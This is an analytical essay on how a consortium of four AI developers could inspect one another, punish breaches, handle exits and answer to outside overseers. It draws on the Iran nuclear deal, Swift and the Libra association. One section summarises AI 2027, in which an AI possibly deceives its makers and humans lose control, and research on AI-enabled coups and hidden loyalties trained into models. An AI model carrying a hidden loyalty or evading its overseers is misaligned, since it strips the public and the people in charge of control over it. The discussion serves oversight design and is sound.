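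METR's report on the four developers includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is weaker on one point, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. B should insist on at least that right, and on more within the consortium, because the partners who read an inspection report already own the system it describes.

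A can fairly keep its other products and its customers' private data to itself. The simplest protection is to run the joint system on separate machines. Where that isn't possible, the partners could use an idea from arms control. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show inspectors only a red or green light, so that they wouldn't learn how the weapon worked. The three built prototypes but never put the method into regular use.

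A program inside a protected area of A's machines could similarly read all 10,000 sessions and pass on only those that break the agreed rules. The secretariat would then not need a sample to find breaches that the program can detect. But all four partners would have to approve the program, so A would know what the program checks for and could learn to avoid detection. A small random sample for human readers, with customers' names removed, would therefore still be worthwhile.

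People can also take secrets with them when they leave, as Khan did when he left the Netherlands. Anyone who inspects A for the consortium should agree not to work on a competing product for a year afterwards. The partners should pay them for that year, because otherwise few good engineers will take the job.

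## Handling breaches, deadlock and exit

If the secretariat finds 60,000 chip-hours that A can't explain, the specimen mandate gives the secretariat's director 24 hours to tell the independent members and every partner not under suspicion. The agreement's breach rules have to cover everything after that. The partners should write those rules early, because A will object to any procedure that B, C and D design after they begin to suspect it.

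### From suspicion to verdict

The secretariat should copy the logs, the power readings and the fingerprints of every running version before A hears of the inquiry, and leave copies with two of the other partners. It can then restrict A's access temporarily. Since nobody has judged A yet, it should suspend only the accounts and training permits of the team concerned and keep the service running for customers. The restriction should lapse after 14 days unless the people who will judge the case renew it. If the suspicion proves wrong, the venture should pay for A's lost work, because otherwise A will have good reason to resist every inquiry.

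The director's staff then establish what happened and report it without proposing a penalty. A receives the report and the evidence, except the names of employees who spoke in confidence, and has ten days to answer. It may bring its own engineers and ask for an outside expert. If the missing hours are a bookkeeping error, A can usually show that at this point.

A has no vote on the verdict. B, C and D have one vote each, because weighted votes would give B a veto. The two independent members can also vote, since a verdict is neither a commercial matter nor a release. Suppose each judge independently gets one case in ten wrong.

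| Votes needed to find a breach | Chance of condemning an innocent partner | Chance that a guilty partner escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of the 3 partners | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All 3 partners | 0.1% | 27% |
| 3 of 5, with the independent members | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5, with the independent members | 0.05% | 8% |

Three votes out of five are enough for most penalties, and four would be sensible for expulsion. If A is guilty but C, which sells through A, always votes to clear it, A's chance of escaping a penalty rises to 5 per cent under the three-vote rule and 34 per cent under the four-vote rule. A partner that depends on the accused should therefore hand its vote to a substitute whom the independent members have chosen in advance.

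If A is penalised but not expelled, it should regain access once it has reversed the change, dealt with the cause and let the secretariat check both. A partner that can never recover its position has little reason to help with the inquiry.

### A ladder of sanctions

| Breach | Sanction | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Late report or missing record | Written warning | Correcting the record within ten days |
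| Repeated unlogged use | Fine, and extra inspections at the partner's expense | Six months of complete logs |
| Unapproved training, or connecting a tool without approval | Larger fine, and no training permits for three months | Reversing the change |
| Hiding evidence, or a second serious breach | Loss of the bond, and no vote on reserved decisions for a year | A new bond and a clean inspection |
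| Copying or selling the weights | Expulsion, with loss of stake and bond | Nothing |

Penalties don't have to escalate one step at a time. Copying the weights leads straight to expulsion, even for a first offence.

Under the earlier deterrence formula, if the other developers catch one breach in four and take back the gain when they do, the fine has to be at least three times the gain. A small fine can lead to more breaches than no fine. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

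If expulsion were the penalty for every breach, B, C and D would seldom carry it out against A. Suppose the venture would be worth only 50 units without A's machines, and A's forfeited share would go to an outsider so that the judges don't profit from expelling A. The other three would then have 60 per cent of 50, or 30 units, where they now have 60. Expelling D might reduce the venture's value from 100 to 95 units, and the others would lose only 4.5. The threat is therefore believable against D but much less so against A.

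A smaller penalty can deter more because judges are more willing to impose it. If they would expel A for only one in ten proven breaches, and expulsion forfeits the 70 units in its stake and bond, A expects to lose 7 units per proven breach. If they would instead fine it 10 units for nine in ten, it expects to lose 9. Having only one, extreme penalty also gives a partner that has already committed a small breach no reason to avoid further breaches. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce contractual penalties that are far out of proportion to the interest they protect.

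### Making the sanction the default

The judges may still fail to agree. In July 2015 Iran and its negotiating partners tried to solve this problem in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

A Joint Commission supervised the agreement. Its eight members were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief. EEAS's *Annex IV*, the part of the agreement that governs the commission, gives each member one vote and requires consensus for most decisions. Five votes were enough to decide a dispute about inspectors' access, so the Western members could win without Iran, Russia or China. Any member could call a meeting, which was to take place within a week, or within three days if the matter was urgent.

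Under the main text (German Federal Foreign Office, 2015), the commission had 15 days to settle a complaint. Foreign ministers then had another 15 days, during which a three-member Advisory Board could also give a non-binding opinion. The commission had up to five more days to consider that opinion. If the complaining country was still dissatisfied and thought the breach significant, it could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the United Nations Security Council, or both.

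Notification started the "snapback". Normally, a proposal for sanctions needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Resolution 2231, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), instead required the Council to vote within 30 days on continuing Iran's sanctions relief. If that vote failed, the old sanctions returned. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing continued relief, and no member could veto their return. If no member proposed the vote within ten days, the Council's president had to propose it. Iran could still avoid the sanctions if the complaining country reported within the 30 days that the matter had been settled. The returning sanctions did not apply retroactively to contracts that had been lawful.

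The whole process could take as little as 65 days, but the members could extend the early stages by consensus. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) notes that the agreement did not limit the number or length of these extensions. Britain, France and Germany opened a dispute on 14 January 2020, and by 4 February the members had extended the first stage indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. Four partners who want a decision should allow only one extension, with a fixed end date.

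### What the default could not repair

The United States had left by then, having stopped taking part on 8 May 2018 and given up its seat on the Joint Commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The agreement gave Iran little recourse. If Iran had complained to the Security Council about the Americans, the vote would have been on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran, and an American veto would have brought the sanctions back. Iran's other remedy was to stop complying, which it began to do in 2019. The Europeans replied that Iran had never taken its complaint through the formal steps. Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* argues that the text supports them, though it is hard to see what those steps would have achieved.

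The American exit also meant that the Europeans, with four votes, needed Russia, China or Iran to reach the five required for decisions on inspectors' access. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback despite having left the deal, and most Council members held that it had lost the right to do so. An agreement between developers should specify which rights a partner loses on the day it leaves.

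On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback themselves, less than two months before that power expired. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. They reached no agreement. On 19 September the Council rejected continued relief by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, according to United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China had voted for relief, so under the normal rule they could have vetoed the sanctions.

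Restoring the sanctions required no vote and was easier than enforcing them. Russia and China call the snapback invalid and say that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the Council's sanctions committee had no chair and couldn't work, and that the two countries had rejected all eight experts proposed to monitor compliance. Extending the experts' mandate did require a vote, and Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September 2026 although eleven members supported it, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

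Inspectors also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. In late October 2026, inspectors still had no access to key sites, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. The returning sanctions didn't cause this loss, which began before the snapback, but they haven't reversed it.

If the four partners adopted a default, A's training permits would end 30 days after a finding of breach unless the judges voted to restore them. An ally could then no longer protect A by abstaining or staying away. A false finding would also take effect automatically, so only a finding by the judges should trigger the default. In the Iran agreement, one partner's complaint could do so. Enforcing the default should require no further vote on staff or budget.

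None of this helps much if A leaves and takes the machines. Expired permits stop only machines that check for them, and A may no longer care about its vote. The others can rely only on what A can't take with it, such as a bond in a neutral account and an encrypted copy of the weights at another site.

### When nobody has broken a rule

Partners can also deadlock in good faith. B and D may refuse the payment tool every month for a year while A and C keep proposing it. Contracts for joint ventures (businesses that two or more companies own together) include several ways to handle a deadlock.

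Partners usually start by sending the dispute to more senior people, as the mandate does when it refers a decision to the chief executives. But this won't resolve a dispute about strategy if the chief executives disagree too. The partners can agree to accept an outside expert's answer to a technical question, such as whether the payment tool passed an agreed test, but the owners have to decide whether the venture should be in the payments business at all.

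A casting vote, which breaks ties, can change every partner's power. Under the majority rule, the four partners tie only when A and D, with 50 votes between them, oppose B and C, with the other 50. If A has the casting vote, its share of the power on the Banzhaf index rises from 5/12 to 1/2. D's share doubles to 1/6, because A can now win with D alone, and B's and C's shares each fall from 1/4 to 1/6. Giving the casting vote to an independent member avoids strengthening any partner, but that member then decides the business question when the partners tie.

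Other tools end a partner's involvement. A put option gives a partner the right to sell its share to the others at an agreed price or by an agreed formula, and a call option gives the others the right to buy it. Both need careful pricing. For example, if D's share is worth 10 units and its put option pays 12 after 90 days of deadlock, D gains 2 by prolonging the deadlock. An independent valuation on the day of the sale removes most of that incentive.

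### The shotgun clause

A buy-sell clause, often called a shotgun clause or a Texas shootout, lets one owner buy out the other without a valuer. One owner names a price, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. An owner who names an unfairly low price therefore risks having to sell at it.

Suppose A, which holds 40 per cent, offers either to buy D's 10 per cent for 8 units or to sell D its own share at the same rate, for 32. D thinks its 10 per cent is worth 12 units, which makes A's share worth 48 to it, so it would gain 16 by buying. But D can't raise 32 units, so it has to sell and loses 4 by its own valuation.

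A has taken very little risk. If A values the whole venture at 100 units, it gains 2 when D sells and loses 8 when D buys, so the low offer is worth making if A thinks D has less than a 20 per cent chance of finding the money. If D sells, A also gets D's votes, which bring it to exactly half. The others then can't pass anything without A, and A's share of the power rises from 5/12 to 3/5.

The partners could give D 90 days to find a backer and let B and C join in the purchase. If B and C agree that A's 40 per cent is worth 40 units, they should be glad to help buy it for 32. All remaining partners should also have the right to buy a departing partner's share in proportion to their own. A would then hold 44.4 per cent after D's exit, and B and C together could still outvote it. Even with these changes, the clause suits two owners of similar size and wealth better than it suits these four.

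Owners rarely use buy-sell clauses. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2010) models a business in which one owner knows more than the other about what it is worth. The owners avoid buy-sell offers and make plain offers to buy or to sell instead, and negotiations sometimes fail. The paper's experiments supported this. D would have reason to hesitate if it didn't know whether its 10 per cent share was worth 8 units or 12, but A, as host, did. Suppose D names a price of 10 for its share. If the share is worth 12, A buys it and D loses 2. If it is worth 8, A sells D its own 40 per cent for 40 units when it is worth 32, and D loses 8.

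Spier argues in New York Business Divorce's *Interview with Professors Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier on Shotguns and Deadlocks* (2013) that the option to trigger a shotgun clause can discipline the owners' negotiations, even if neither uses it. This depends on both owners being able to pay for a buyout.

### How joint ventures end

Researchers usually study how long joint ventures last by measuring the hazard rate, the share of surviving ventures that end in a given year, because no single average describes their lifespans. Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* gives these rates for 92 American manufacturing ventures and says such businesses are unusually fragile because the partners compete with each other as well as with other firms. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, a study of electronics ventures, found that the failure rate peaks in a venture's middle years.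 It also found that ventures whose partners competed outside the agreement were significantly less likely to survive.

If a venture has a 5 per cent chance of ending in each of its first two years, 15 per cent in each of the next four and 8 per cent in each of the four after that, it has about a one in three chance of lasting ten years. These rates are invented to match the pattern, but they suggest settling the exit terms well before the third year, when the risk rises. A, B, C and D are rivals by definition, so they start with the disadvantage found in the electronics study.

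A joint venture can end without having failed. Many contracts allow one partner to sell its stake to another, as *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* points out, so a venture can disappear from the statistics while the business carries on. *Joint venture ownership changes and parent firm performance* found that termination often hurts the parent companies but sometimes raises their value.

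*The Termination of International Joint Ventures* (2015) found that the larger a partner's initial share, and the more it later added, the more likely it was to acquire the whole venture. Ventures that the partners founded from scratch were more likely to close than those that one partner had previously owned outright. On this evidence, A is the most likely final owner, and the others should negotiate their sale price with that in mind.

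Research on how the number of partners and their shares affect stability is less settled. *Determinants of duration in marketing versus manufacturing international joint ventures*, which covers 1985 to 1995, found that ventures were more stable when they had equal shares and more partners, but other data show that young ventures with many partners are less stable. All of this evidence is a rough guide for a business whose main asset fits on a drive, because it comes from companies that made or sold ordinary products.

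### Libra and the seven departures

In June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency to be run by an association in Geneva. The association's 28 founding members included Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe, eBay, Uber, Spotify, Vodafone and several investment firms and charities. Each was expected to put in at least $10 million, and Facebook was to have no more votes than any other member. But the members had signed only non-binding letters, so they could leave with almost no penalty.

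Governments objected at once, fearing that a private currency could help criminals and weaken state control over money. PayPal left the association on 4 October. On 8 October two American senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that regulators might look harder at their other business if they stayed in it. All three left on 11 October, along with eBay and Mercado Pago. Booking Holdings followed three days later, as the remaining 21 members were signing the charter. By then the association had lost nearly all its large payment companies, the members best able to get shops to accept the currency.

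Members left Libra because regulators could threaten their profitable businesses, and their share of the project was not worth that risk. The voting rules had nothing to do with their departures. Several members had to decide at the same time, and each departure made the project less attractive to those still deciding. A consortium can slow such departures by requiring six months' notice and continued payments in the meantime, though no notice period would have satisfied the regulators.

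The association scaled down its plans and changed its name to Diem in December 2020. In October 2021 five Democratic senators called on Facebook to shut the project down, according to The Block's *Diem Association confirms sale of crypto payment network to Silvergate*. On 31 January 2022 Diem (2022) announced the sale of its intellectual property and other assets to Silvergate, a Californian bank. DW's *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure* reports a price of $182 million. Stuart Levey, the chief executive, said that federal regulators had praised the design but made clear that "the project could not move ahead".

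*Silvergate acquisition of Diem Payment Network* (Cardinal, 2022) lists Meta (Facebook's new name), Coinbase, Shopify, Uber and Lyft among the association's remaining members at the time of the sale. The association could sell its assets as a package because it, not its individual members, owned them, but its engineers' knowledge was harder to sell. Former Diem engineers founded Aptos and Mysten Labs and built new payment networks with Move, the programming language they had developed for Libra. They were free to use Move because its code was public.

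### What a leaving partner takes

An AI consortium will want to keep its work private, but when a partner leaves, its engineers will still remember which training methods worked, which failed and roughly what the next version will need. The partner may also have a copy of the weights. The agreement should therefore deal with knowledge and weights separately.

Microsoft and OpenAI have been separating gradually, with an end date for each right, which is easier than dividing everything on one day. Their terms of October 2025 set an earlier end date for Microsoft's access to research methods than for its rights to models and products. According to Lockwood's summary of the announcement, the research methods did not include the weights, the model designs or the code for running and adapting the models, and Microsoft kept its rights to these. Microsoft could also try to build AGI without OpenAI.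 If it used OpenAI's technology to do so, limits on computing power would apply, according to heise online's *Microsoft and OpenAI agree on new partnership rules*, but these were far above what leading models then needed. In April 2026 Microsoft's licence, which runs to 2032, became non-exclusive (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

The four partners could start from terms like these:

| What the partner has | If it leaves by agreement | If the others expel it for a breach |
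|---|---|---|
| Stake | The others buy it at an independent valuation, paying over two years | It goes to the agreed outsider |
| Use of the system | Twelve months as an ordinary customer | Ends at once |
| Copies of the weights | It deletes them, and the secretariat checks its machines | The same, with inspections for two more years |
| Right to retrain | Only for a named version, and only if it pays | None |
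| Share of the key | The others replace it on the day of exit | The others replace it when they suspend the partner |
| Knowledge | Staff keep their general skills, but code and documents stay confidential | The same |

The right to retrain needs a precise definition. D might delete the weights but then use distillation, training a new model on thousands of answers saved from the old one. If the agreement forbids only "copying the weights", D can do this legally. The ban should also cover training on saved answers. It should expire after a set period, perhaps 18 months, because the old system will soon be worth little and a permanent ban on using general knowledge would be hard to enforce.

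The promise to delete all copies is the weakest, because the secretariat can't prove that none remain. Holding back part of the sale price would not do much to enforce it. A former partner has no stake left to lose, so if a hidden copy is worth 60 units and the others have a 30 per cent chance of discovering it, they would have to hold back 140 units to deter D from keeping one, but D's whole share is worth only 10. The partners are much safer if D never had a complete, readable copy, which is a strong reason to set up joint key holding on the first day.

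Changing the keys is easier. In the earlier example, the secret was 7 and the partners' shares lay on the line 7 + 3x. When D leaves, the others can switch to a new line with the same secret, such as 7 + 5x, which on the eleven-hour clock gives A a share of 1, B 6 and C 0. If D combines its old share with A's new one, it gets 6 instead of 7. The others must also erase their old shares, or D could use one of them to open an old encrypted file. They should then encrypt the current weights with a new key.

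The remaining partners also have to decide again how many keys to require. If the rule was any three of four, still requiring three would give each of them a veto, and under the earlier assumptions all three would be available only 86 per cent of the time. Requiring two raises availability to 99 per cent, but it also raises the chance that enough keys are compromised from 0.01 to 0.7 per cent.

If A leaves, the most urgent task is to keep the system running. The others should have the right to rent A's machines for a year, under the secretariat's supervision, while they move the service to another host. They should practise the move annually. Suppose an unprepared move would stop the service for six months. The venture makes a profit of 10 units a year, so the stoppage would cost it 5 units, and a standby contract at 0.5 units a year would pay for itself if A has more than a 10 per cent chance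 of leaving in any year. The contract would be worth buying at lower odds too, because customers may not come back after six months without the service, and A will be selling them a replacement.

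## Keeping the partners answerable to outsiders

Rules about breaches and exits protect the partners from one another. They do nothing for customers whom all four partners have agreed to mislead.

Suppose the payment tool has been overcharging customers by amounts so small that few have noticed. Admitting it would cost the venture 20 units in refunds and lost sales. If outsiders discover the overcharging later, fines and lost trust will raise the cost to 60. The partners put the chance of discovery at one in five, so silence costs them 12 units on average, 8 less than admitting it. A's share of that saving is 3.2 units, B's 2.4, C's 1.6 and D's 0.8. B has a reason to check whether A is stealing the system, because B would lose money from the theft. But all four partners gain from hiding the overcharging, so monitoring one another more closely would change nothing. Admitting it becomes cheaper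 than silence only when the chance of discovery by outsiders rises above one in three.

### Inspectors with a reason to keep quiet

The secretariat would probably notice the overcharging. The economist Jean Tirole explained in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) why an inspector in that position may say nothing. His model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. Output depends on the worker's effort and on conditions that the worker can see but the owner can't. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of those conditions and can hide it but not forge it.

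When conditions are bad, the worker wants the owner to see proof of them, because it excuses a poor result. When conditions are good, the worker could reach an ordinary result with little effort and would pay the supervisor not to reveal them. So the supervisor tends to become the worker's advocate, passing on evidence that helps the worker and withholding the rest.

In the consortium, the public is in the owner's position, the secretariat is the supervisor, and the partners together are the worker. Let S be what the partners save by silence, and let t be the value to an inspector of each unit they spend on buying it. Hidden favours are clumsier than cash, so t is below 1. The inspector will report the fault only if the reward for doing so, r, is large enough:

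r ≥ tS

With S at 8 and t at 0.5, the reward has to be 4 units, enough to fund the secretariat for eight years. Reducing S or t costs less than paying that reward. If the chance of outside discovery rises from 20 to 30 per cent, S falls to 2 and the reward to 1. A ban on later jobs with the partners lowers t.

Favours to an evaluator can also be given openly. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, puts Anthropic's contract with its evaluator Accenture at $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture might lose a lot of money by reporting an unwelcome finding, which could influence it even without a bribe.

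Inspectors who share in the venture's profits have more reason to stop theft but less reason to report overcharging. Suppose the secretariat's staff own 2 per cent of the venture. A theft that destroys 50 units costs them 1 unit, so they have good reason to stop it. Reporting the overcharging costs the venture 8 units on average and them 0.16, so they have a small reason to let it pass. Shares therefore suit inspectors who protect the partners from one another, but anyone who reports to the public should have a fixed salary.

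Employees who hold shares face the same conflict. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign even though he thought he was giving up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. Most people would find it hard to make Kokotajlo's choice, so the partners' agreement should forbid such terms.

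### A committee that commands a superintelligence

The owners of a much more capable system could do far more harm than overcharging. Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues described an extreme case in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. A fictional American company has built an AI that may be deceiving it. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence, company leaders and government officials form a joint Oversight Committee. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and people lose control of AI altogether. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 8–2 to stop and reassess. Engineers then build a model whose reasoning they can read, and its successors become superintelligent and remain obedient.

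In the second ending of *AI 2027*, an AI that can outthink every government and company obeys a committee of about ten people. The public has to depend on the members' restraint, which they mostly show in the story. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented this ending as better than the first, but did not recommend it as a plan.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how such power might lead to a takeover. Someone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. AI that does their work would remove that check. In the paper's scenarios, leaders might deploy AI that is openly loyal to them, or a developer might train a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then adopt. A small group might also have exclusive use of AI that is very good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The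 argument rests on past coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so it can't establish how likely a takeover is.

Sam Altman expressed a similar fear in August 2026, warning that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026). The same concern applies to a consortium of four companies.

### Are several controllers safer than one?

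Suppose each partner has a 10 per cent chance, over ten years, of becoming willing to use the system to seize power. With A in sole control, the risk is 10 per cent. If using the system requires consent from any three of the four partners, and their intentions are independent, the risk falls to about 0.4 per cent. If each partner has a working copy and can act alone, the risk rises to 34 per cent. Adding controllers therefore makes the public safer only if misuse requires several of them to consent.

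A shared temptation weakens this protection, as a flaw in shared key software would. If there is a 5 per cent chance that all four give in together, perhaps because a government is about to break up the venture, the three-key rule leaves a risk of just over 5 per cent. Four companies that work in one industry and hold shares in the same asset are likely to feel the same temptations. Adding a partner with different interests, such as a public body, reduces the risk more than adding another developer would.

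A model with a hidden loyalty can be released no matter how many partners' keys are required. If A's engineers train the model to favour A, the other partners may test it, find nothing and sign the release. The keys would then protect a version that already contains the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits that look specifically for secret loyalties, though methods for finding a carefully hidden one are immature.

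A committee can also shrink as its members expel one another. In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied ruling groups that no outside power restrains. In their model, any majority can permanently expel the rest, and nobody can make a binding promise. Among three members of nearly equal strength, two could expel the third. But the slightly stronger of the two could then expel the other, so the weaker one needs the third member for protection. By the same reasoning, a group of seven is stable because any four, five or six who took over would go on to expel some of their own. A group of ten is unstable because seven of them can safely remove the other three.

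The stable sizes in this model are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The model leaves out the friendships, reputations and courts that real committees have. But a committee with an obedient superintelligence might have little to fear from courts, so the partners should make expulsion harder before the system becomes that powerful. Expelling a member shouldn't reduce the number of consents needed for a reserved decision, and someone other than the remaining members should choose the replacement.

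### Central banks and Swift

For decades, banks have run a jointly owned system under outside oversight. Swift, a cooperative founded in Belgium in 1973, carries the messages that banks use to order payments. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use it. Swift holds no customers' money, so ordinary banking supervision doesn't fit it, but a long outage could disrupt payments around the world.

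The central banks of the Group of Ten, a set of large economies, oversee Swift together. The National Bank of Belgium leads because Swift is based near Brussels. The bank deals with Swift day to day and shares what it learns with the others, including the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. Since 2012, a wider forum has kept central banks in countries such as China and India informed.

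The overseers expect Swift to manage its risks, protect information, keep the service running, plan its technology and communicate with users. They can question managers and ask for board papers, audit reports and incident records. But Swift doesn't need a licence from them, and they have traditionally had no power to fine it. They rely mainly on moral suasion, central bankers' term for recommending a change and continuing to ask for it. This has some force because many of the same central banks supervise the banks that own Swift. Outsiders would have no comparable leverage over A, B, C and D unless a law gave it to them.

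Swift's overseers once knew about a serious matter that the public didn't. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain Swift's records of international payments. Swift told the Group of Ten central banks, which considered the matter outside their remit and treated it as confidential. Most people learned of it from newspapers in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that Swift had broken data protection law, though it took a more favourable view in 2008 after it had investigated further and Swift had made changes.

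An overseer whose remit covers only reliability may not report privacy problems. The remit for overseeing the AI system should include harm to users and the public, and name other authorities the overseer must inform.

Oversight of Swift's core network also missed weaknesses in its customers' systems. In February 2016 thieves broke into Bangladesh Bank's computers and used its Swift connection to order transfers of nearly $1 billion, of which they stole $81 million. Swift's central systems had worked as designed. Swift then introduced compulsory security controls for its customers, which suggests that an overseer of the payment tool should check customers' installations as well as A's data centre.

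Governments used law when they wanted to be certain of a result. In March 2012, for example, an EU regulation required Swift to disconnect listed Iranian banks. Moral suasion is better suited to an owner who broadly agrees with the overseer and needs some encouragement.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no government overseer like the National Bank of Belgium. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information. A news aggregator later reported that it had launched, but by early December none of the three companies appeared to have announced this, so the authority is probably still a plan. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI confirmed the three were working on the idea, which came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the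 head of Google DeepMind.

The authority would support outside testing before models are released, set rules for reporting accidents, decide how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. 李 reports these details in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, citing people close to the talks. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or who could join. It did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. The authority would define which models need assessment, so its founders would influence which of their competitors it examines.

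It is also difficult to keep outside overseers independent of the companies. Hassabis wrote that most of the money should come from industry, because testing needs expensive computers and expert staff. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who both know the subject well but have ties to the companies. Barnes runs METR, which depends on the companies for access, and Christiano would be judging OpenAI while sitting on the board of its foundation. Some of the people being considered had not yet been approached.

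The companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, as their model. Brokers fund this private body, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews its rules and penalties. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from within it.

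A standards authority without these features would resemble FINRA mainly in how it is funded. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support in the administration. The new body's enforcement powers were still unclear. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly objects to Amodei's comparison of independent evaluators with bank regulators, arguing that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

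The authority could still be useful. A common format for reporting accidents would let outsiders compare companies, and a company that had publicly accepted a standard would find it embarrassing to abandon it. But embarrassment is a weak penalty for a company that thinks it is about to win a market.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for developers to adopt shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the test for the first would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI argued that without shared standards, a cautious developer falls behind. It had paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar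 care.

It proposed to measure progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of N words, or pieces of words, that actually come next,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pN) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25 per cent has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50 per cent has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. The measure is precise and takes little computation, and OpenAI published its own scores. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same hidden text and divides it up the same way. A model may also become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for instance if its owner connects a payment tool or gives it more computing time per answer, so a limit on perplexity alone wouldn't catch A's original proposal.

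In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The planned standards authority could do the checking, although it has no announced penalties either.

On the same day, Amodei (2026) offered a different answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for legislation on five principles, including testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Under his plan, the law could stop training or deployment when capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. He argued that one company breaking a voluntary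 promise is enough to endanger the public, which is a fair criticism of any arrangement that members may leave.

### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Rivals who meet to discuss safety can also agree not to compete. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in a similar case that involved no price fixing. The two companies and Daimler had used regular technical meetings to agree on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and on how far a car should travel between refills. All three could clean exhaust better than the law required, and each gave the others some assurance that it wouldn't compete by doing so. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it reported the arrangement.

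Four AI developers could agree that none would offer stronger safeguards than the others. Their common standard should therefore be a minimum that each is free to exceed.

Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the waiver would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that such limits raise serious questions under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, because they may look like agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. Good intentions may not be a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, engineers defended a professional rule against bidding on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself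 was the danger.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that this legal risk deters laboratories from testing jointly and sharing information even when the public would benefit. One remedy proposed in Lawfare is for the agencies to announce that they will weigh the effects of good-faith safety research instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

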